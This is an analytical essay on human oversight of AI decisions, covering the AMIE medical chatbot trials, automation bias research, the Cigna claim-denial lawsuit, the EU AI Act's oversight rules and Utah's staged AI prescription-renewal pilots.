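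A strict ban on advice could be dangerous in an emergency. Read literally, Vedadi and colleagues' definition of advice includes telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital now, because that is a recommendation based on her symptoms. If the interface waits for a physician who reads the case hours later, she may come to harm. Physicians' most common edits included adding advice to seek more urgent care, both in the AI's cases and in the clinicians'. An operator should therefore write down in advance which warnings the interface must give without waiting for anyone, even though this lets it make one kind of individual recommendation.

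Other companies limit the interface's tasks instead of reviewing each sentence. Hippocratic AI uses its conversational agents for relatively low-risk work, such as checking that patients take their medication or following up after a hospital stay, and a dedicated safety agent monitors the conversation. An interface is much easier to control when it has no diagnosis to reveal, but it also does less of the physician's work.

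### What happened with real patients

Google's next trial involved real patients but relaxed the restriction. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. At the end of the chat, this version of AMIE, which ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models, showed patients a list of possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps, with a clear disclaimer that these were topics to discuss with their doctor. Under the 2025 definition, a list based on a patient's own symptoms would arguably count as individual advice, however tentative the wording.

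Safety depended on live supervision instead. A physician watched each chat by video call and screen sharing, and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, or if the patient asked. After the chat, the same physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

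The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they did sometimes have to intervene. Brodeur and colleagues mention three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Brodeur and colleagues' study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to the Google blog post *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

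The absence of stops is also limited evidence of safety. The trial excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies. No participant turned out to need emergency care, so the trial couldn't show whether AMIE would have recognised such a case. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Even without these problems, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

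Patients who see an interface's diagnoses risk accepting a wrong one, as the accuracy figures show. Eight weeks later, the researchers took final diagnoses from the medical records of the 98 patients who had also attended their appointment. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases, placed it in the top three in 75%, and ranked it first in 56%. Patients who treated the first item as the answer would therefore have been wrong in 44% of cases. The 56% isn't directly comparable with the 81.7% in the simulated trial, because invented cases have a known answer, while real complaints often clear up before anyone confirms the cause.

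A list of possibilities can influence the doctor as well. In 16 of the 60 surveys the doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. They found the material helpful in 33 of the other 44, and in 57% of the 44 they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the appointment. The surveys don't show whether the diagnoses or the fuller history made the difference. Several supervisors worried about anchoring, in which a doctor settles too early on the first diagnosis suggested. The interface may have affected the doctors' decisions even though it made none itself and labelled its suggestions as tentative.

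Physicians who did not know the source of each diagnosis and treatment plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, the doctors had the patients' records, could examine the patients, and in many cases had read AMIE's transcript first, so the comparison was not between independent opinions. The trial also had no group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE beforehand, so it can't show whether patients were better off for using it.

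A larger trial should help with that question. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a study with the American healthcare provider Included Health to compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice. The study was still under way in August, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Meanwhile, simulations have strengthened the case for letting the AI say more. Google reported in June that a version of AMIE for managing disease over time had matched 21 primary care doctors in overall reasoning and produced more precise plans, again with actors as patients.

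No published AMIE trial has yet had real patients use an interface that withholds its diagnosis. Real patients may press harder for an answer than actors following a script, and they have to wait for a physician's reply. An operator that wants to use such an interface would have to find out for itself how often patients extract advice from it and how many give up and ask an unrestricted chatbot instead.

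## Does a person's sign-off make the decision better?

The credit officer can correct the model's errors, but she can also overturn its correct answers. Let *a* be the share of files the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and *h* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Accuracy after review is:

a + (1 − a)c − ah

The lender's model is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9). Suppose the officer corrects 30% of its errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 files, she fixes 30 of the model's 100 errors and makes 45 of its 900 correct answers wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

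Review raises accuracy only if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which here is 9. The more accurate the model, the more discerning the reviewer must be, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to overturn. The table shows results for the same officer on the borderline and clear files from the earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile.

| Files reviewed | Model alone | *c*/*h* must exceed | After this officer's review |
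|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline files | 78% | about 3.5 | 80.7% |
| All files | 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| Clear files | 98% | 49 | 93.7% |

In practice she would probably overturn fewer of the clear files, so the last row may be too harsh. The lender also sends her only refusals, so *a* should be the share of refusals that are right. If the lender uses a cautious cut-off and refuses many people who would have repaid, that share is lower than 90% and review has a better chance of helping, though the lender can't easily measure that share.

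The formula counts every error equally. If each error she corrects would have caused a loss of *L* and each error she introduces causes a loss of *M*, review reduces total losses when (1 − *a*)*cL* is greater than *ahM*. With the officer's numbers, *L* has to be more than 1.5 times *M*. A doctor who catches missed tumours but orders some unnecessary scans could easily reduce total losses while lowering accuracy. For loans, the result depends on whose losses count, since the officer corrects wrong refusals, which mainly hurt applicants, and introduces bad loans, which mainly hurt the lender.

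### What happens when people have the last word

Most experiments test whether AI helps a person do a task. An operator with a strong expert model needs to know whether adding a person beats the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

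People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were more accurate than the AI, but scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, as in the lender's case.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the difference clearly because it used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On classifying images of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. The formula implies that people changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers about hotels to wrong ones, and corrected at least 63% of its errors about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

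Newer AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Its October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. Results varied widely between experiments, so an operator can't infer its own reviewers' performance from either average.

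Trials with medical professionals show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors made better diagnoses both ways than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right on their own kept their answer 92% of the time if none of its citations appeared to support it, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. Supporting citations also made physicians who had been wrong more willing to accept a correct answer, raising the rate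 from 34% to 77%. With a convincing source, reviewers therefore spoil fewer correct answers (lower *h*) but also catch fewer errors (lower *c*).

AI advice can also make experts slightly less accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested whether pathology experts changed their estimates of tumour cell percentage after seeing AI advice. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. In 29 cases this fixed an error, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The balance would have been different if the AI had been right more often.

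A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had a better overall result. Participants read each image before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. If those effects held at any error rate, the feedback would help as long as the AI was right on more than about a quarter of the images. That is a low requirement for an adviser, and much lower than the one a reviewer must meet to improve on a system that is already right nine times in ten.

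### Why reviewers let errors through

The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table uses the formula to estimate the radiologists' accuracy on those 40 mammograms, where the suggestions alone were 70% accurate.

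| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced readers would have improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. A real product should be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital. Expertise did help, but even the best group missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

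Reviewers make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies the same behaviour in AI security auditors, takes this distinction from research on human operators. If the default model lists a high debt ratio as its reason for a refusal, the officer may check the debts carefully and never notice that the chat assistant entered the wrong income.

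Distrusting a wrong recommendation doesn't reliably stop people from accepting it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI when classifying images. Specialists who can judge the evidence for themselves seem to have less need to defer to AI.

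The lender's officer can check a stated income against a payslip, but she has no similar way to check a 27% chance of default. Without other information about the applicant, she can only guess whether the model has made a mistake. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

The pathology experts abandoned correct judgements in about 7% of assessments whether or not they were under time pressure, but their estimates ended up further from the truth when they were. Although this is only a descriptive result from a small sample, it suggests that giving reviewers more time would make their mistakes less severe without making them much rarer.

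It is hard to stay alert for rare errors. If the officer reads 50 clear files a day and the model is wrong on 2% of them, she will face about one error a day, and nobody will tell her which file it is in. Experiments in which the AI is wrong a third of the time can't show how well people catch errors this rare.

Disagreeing with the model may also be more work and riskier for the officer than agreeing with it. She can confirm a refusal by clicking a button, but to overturn it she probably has to write a justification, and if the borrower then defaults, the loan is on record as her decision. If she confirms a wrong refusal, the loan is never made, so repayment can't reveal the mistake. An officer who wants to protect her position would therefore confirm almost every decision the model proposes, which makes *c* and *h* both close to zero. The lender then pays for a review that leaves accuracy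 almost unchanged.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of nominal review involves a much simpler system than a default model. The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to identify treatments billed without a diagnosis that its coverage policies accept. A doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director then signs the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that doctors used this method to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one said that they just clicked and submitted the denials.

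Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, it calls the article misleading and the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that PxDx speeds up approvals. It also says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and could overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has said that only a small subset of services goes through the process, Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

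Cigna may be right that most of the denials were correct, which is part of its defence. If a simple rule correctly identifies claims that the plan doesn't cover, a doctor who approves its output in a second does little harm to accuracy. But she doesn't improve it either, and patients whose plans promise a doctor's judgement don't get it.

The lawsuit depends largely on the promise in the plaintiffs' plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors signed the denials. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected that reading, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also let a claim proceed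 under a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx was not used on their requests and those plaintiffs offered none in reply.

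The case is set for trial on 30 November 2027 under an existing order. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) ended the claims of one of the three remaining plaintiffs on 12 August 2026. Twelve days later, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the other two until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna until January 2027 to reply. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

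### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they generally assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't, so the policies give little protection. Green also argues that an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify adopting a system that would be unacceptable on its own, and then blame the front-line worker when the system fails. He would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan for public approval.

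The experiments support Green's first point for tasks where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer but, as the bird images show, they don't support a general claim that review fails. This limit matters less to his argument because he would still allow oversight that an agency had tested. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), also accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions that check the overseers too, instead of assuming that they will do the job well.

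Another reply is that an oversight rule gives people something to enforce. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case could challenge the process itself because their plans and California law required a professional's decision. Without those requirements, they might have had to show that each denial was wrong. But the case also supports Green, because the plaintiffs say Cigna's doctors signed denials in bulk even with the requirements in place. Such a rule is more useful to patients who find out how the insurer made its decisions.

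Ji raises a different objection: research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional using the AI and neglects the person the decision affects. Even a careful credit officer can't allow for a bank's mistake if nobody has told her about it. Letting the applicant see and challenge the reasons for a refusal may therefore improve the decision more than having the officer spend longer on the same file.

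### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent law of the kind Green criticises. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

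- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, Articles 14 and 26 would make it hard to defend a process in which an officer has no practical way to refuse the model's recommendation. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no share of errors that overseers must catch. A lender could train its officers about automation bias, give them an override button and still not know whether their reviews improve decisions.

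These obligations were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. This law is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation. Under *Article 113* of the amended EU AI Act, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under EU product safety laws, which cover many medical devices.

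### How to make a review worth having

An operator can ask the reviewer to decide before she sees the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that this reduces overreliance. It doesn't eliminate overreliance, since the physicians, pathologists and radiography participants all gave a first judgement and still sometimes abandoned a correct one. Deciding first also means that the reviewer has to do the whole task herself, so the operator loses much of the time the model was supposed to save.

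The first judgement is more useful if the lender keeps it as an independent opinion. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), it is well known that statistically combining separate human and AI judgements gives better results than either alone, but it is much less clear when people benefit from reacting to the AI's output. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the same benefit from combining judgements in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, and attributes it to people and AI making different kinds of mistakes.

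Suppose the officer is right on 80% of files, the model on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 74 files in 100 and be right on 72 of those. They will disagree on the other 26, which contain eight of the model's ten errors. Comparing their separate answers is a much better way to find errors than asking the officer to pick them out after seeing the model's answer. But a disagreement doesn't show who is right. The model is right in 18 of the 26, so the lender would lose accuracy if it always sided with the officer.

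If a second officer who is also right 80% of the time decides the 26 disputed files without seeing either answer, overall accuracy rises to 92.8%. The true gain would be smaller, because people and models tend to make mistakes on the same files. It could disappear if the second officer sees the model's score or knows that a senior colleague has already signed. The AI Act generally requires a similar check for remote biometric identification, with two people separately confirming a match before anyone acts on it.

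The AI can also be the second reader. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested physicians looking for collapsed lungs and reports that emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases improved by 42.6 percentage points with AI assistance. This arrangement suits tasks in which software can point out things that people miss but can then confirm for themselves. People can't confirm a predicted loan default this way, because there is nothing comparable to look at.

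An operator can use seeded test cases to check whether its reviewers are catching errors. The lender could mix in files with a planted mistake, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip, and count how many the officer corrects. It would also need files known to be correct, to count how many she wrongly changes. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so a single officer's score would take months to become reliable. Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert and give them feedback they never get from real refusals. However, these cases test only for mistakes someone thought to plant.

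Limits on caseload are easier to introduce, and Cigna's reported figures show why an operator might need them. An officer with seven hours and 70 files has six minutes for each. If checking the documents properly takes ten minutes, the lender has assigned more files than the officer can fully review. But more time won't help an officer who has nothing further to check. The pathology results also suggest that unhurried experts give in to wrong advice about as often as hurried ones.

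The most promising change is to give the person a different job from the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, but the comparison was exploratory and can't show that the division caused the improvement. Their 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. At the lender, the officer could check the inputs against the documents and call the applicant about the two late payments, instead of estimating the risk of default a second time. If she learns that a bank had frozen the account by mistake, she has a reason to overturn the refusal even if she can't forecast defaults better than the model.

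## How can a system be given more authority in stages?

The best-documented attempt to withdraw human review in stages is in Utah, where Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. American law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive some state rules to test an AI service. In the Utah Department of Commerce's January 2026 announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the waiver law said the partnership would support human judgement instead of replacing it. In the pilot's last phase, however, the chatbot would renew most prescriptions without a doctor seeing them.

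### From approving every renewal to checking a sample

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is still titled a draft. A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a doctor.

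The AI can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but it can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if they have doubts.

Schedule B of the agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
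2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall results every year.

News reports describe the phases differently. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. IT Brief UK reports that doctors will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be stricter than the test in Schedule B.

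The AI gains the most authority between the first and second phases. A doctor can stop a bad renewal in phase one but can only correct it in phase two, perhaps after the patient has taken the drug, and Schedule B sets no deadline for the phase-two review. Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before it advances to the next phase. The Office therefore has to decide what counts as good enough after results have started to arrive.

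### Who is responsible for a bad renewal?

Doctronic develops and operates the service and also supplies the reviewers, so responsibility is less scattered than in the lender's case. Under the agreement, the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, and patients who are harmed keep their legal remedies against it. The state decides how much authority the AI gets, but Doctronic must cover the two state agencies' losses from any claims over the pilot.

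Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, it must give the company's name and contact details, say that it is generative AI, explain how Doctronic will use the patient's data and tell her how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge all this before continuing. Doctronic sends the Office monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often the chatbot and doctors agree, and must report complaints and any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

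Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone. The agreement protects that doctor from licensing penalties if she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This protection appears to end if she phones the patient to check something, which would give a doctor who has doubts a reason not to call. The agreement also doesn't stop a patient from suing her.

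Doctronic has arranged malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to IT Brief UK. The company says this aligns the AI's legal responsibility with that of a prescribing doctor. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will be paid, but it doesn't determine whether the patient wins. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has pointed out that courts have not settled liability for such systems.

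For the pilot's first four months, Doctronic's terms of service undercut the agreement. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", said that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals in the pilot from the other two terms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. A court might have refused to enforce the old terms, but a patient who read them could easily have concluded that complaining was pointless.

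### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

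For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, of which the first doctor approved 66 and questioned six. It escalated the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. The first doctor therefore agreed with the AI's choice about 85 times.

These results are well below what the company's earlier data suggested. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that, when the pilot began, a state spokesperson cited Doctronic data in which the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The company's proposal gives a similar figure, 99.2%, from a study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Renewing a long-term drug is a different task, and the gap is a good reason to have doctors check the first live cases.

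The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the AI does well. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The 97% approval rate may also be too high, because a second doctor looked only at the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. In most of these cases, the second doctor thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information. If doctors differ that often, a second doctor might also have questioned some renewals the first had approved.

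According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable test of how well the AI imitates doctors, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot didn't ask about a new symptom, the AI and the doctor could make the same mistake. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate. A renewal that everyone approves can still cause harm months later, and the patient may never tell Doctronic.

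The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst, but outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses. Because a doctor had authorised every prescription, the absence of reported incidents can't show how safe the AI would be on its own. The Office also had no robust evidence yet that the service benefited patients.

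### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

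The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to help examine the results.

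I think the state was right that phase one gave little reason for an emergency suspension. But that argument holds only while a doctor approves every renewal, and the board objected mainly to renewals without a doctor's approval. The American College of Physicians made a narrower request, that the board oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which supported suspension, warned that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

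The Office's May memo partly supports the doctors' case. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function or why a specialist stopped a treatment. The Office conceded that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. But it decided not to require access to medical records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and could lose a convenient way to renew their medicines. Instead, it proposed that the chatbot recommend sharing records or having a free video appointment, and note why patients decline.

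The Office argued that this was acceptable because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, it proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results for apixaban, two other drugs that prevent clots, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state's slides show that one drug came off the list. The board's criticism therefore seems to have improved the pilot, even though the pilot was never suspended.

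The argument for continuing is that the existing system also harms people. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but only where patients missed doses because they ran out of refills. The pilot hasn't yet measured whether patients take their medicines more reliably.

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, though the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. The federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, could also claim authority over the chatbot but has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill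 prescriptions?* (2026).

### Two later pilots with clearer tests

Utah's later agreements specify pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce. It may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

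Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes beyond renewals. Its AI examines photographs of an adult's face and can issue a first prescription for mild to moderate acne. Doctors handle any treatment that isn't applied to the skin, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains. Nolla's review stages in the table come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

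| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve beforehand | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Agreement needed to move up | None stated in Schedule B | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95% |

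Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before each move. Doctronic's 91% would fail both companies' tests. Its 97% would pass Nolla's test but not Legion's, so whether Doctronic would pass Nolla's test depends on whether a second doctor's opinion counts.

A higher pass mark isn't necessarily a better test. If doctors reviewing Doctronic's cases agree on only about nine cases in ten, even an excellent AI could not reach 99% agreement with reviewers who judge independently. Legion's narrower task may produce less disagreement. If it doesn't, a score above 99% could mean that the reviewers are approving whatever they see.

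The state also seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. Members of the medical licensing board helped develop the Nolla pilot, KSL reports. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the Office must receive those terms before launch. Nolla's 12-month term started when the service opened, while Doctronic's started at signing, more than two months before its launch. Doctronic's term was due to end in October 2026 unless the Office granted the single extension the agreement allows.

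The programme is still growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth pilot, with August AI. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no such error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

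(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate could still be as high as | Serious errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Doctronic's AI could therefore complete phase one perfectly and still make a serious error as often as once in 84 cases. A clean record through phase two would lower that upper limit to about one in 400. The true rate could be far lower, but the pilot would not have shown that.

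The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every serious error. If only half are noticed, the possible rates double. And it gives an average for all drugs combined. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, many drugs will have one patient or none in phase one, so finding no serious errors would be almost no evidence about apixaban.

Nolla's requirement of zero serious adverse events has the same weakness. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without an incident, even if no doctor were checking its prescriptions. It would have only a 5% chance of getting through all 600, but by then 500 people would have received prescriptions that no doctor had approved in advance.

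### What should move a system up, or back?

While doctors approve every case, the errors they stop are the most useful thing to count, because they show what the AI would have done alone. The state could ask independent doctors to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, and to question some patients directly to find out what the chatbot failed to ask. These doctors would then grade each error by the harm it could have caused.

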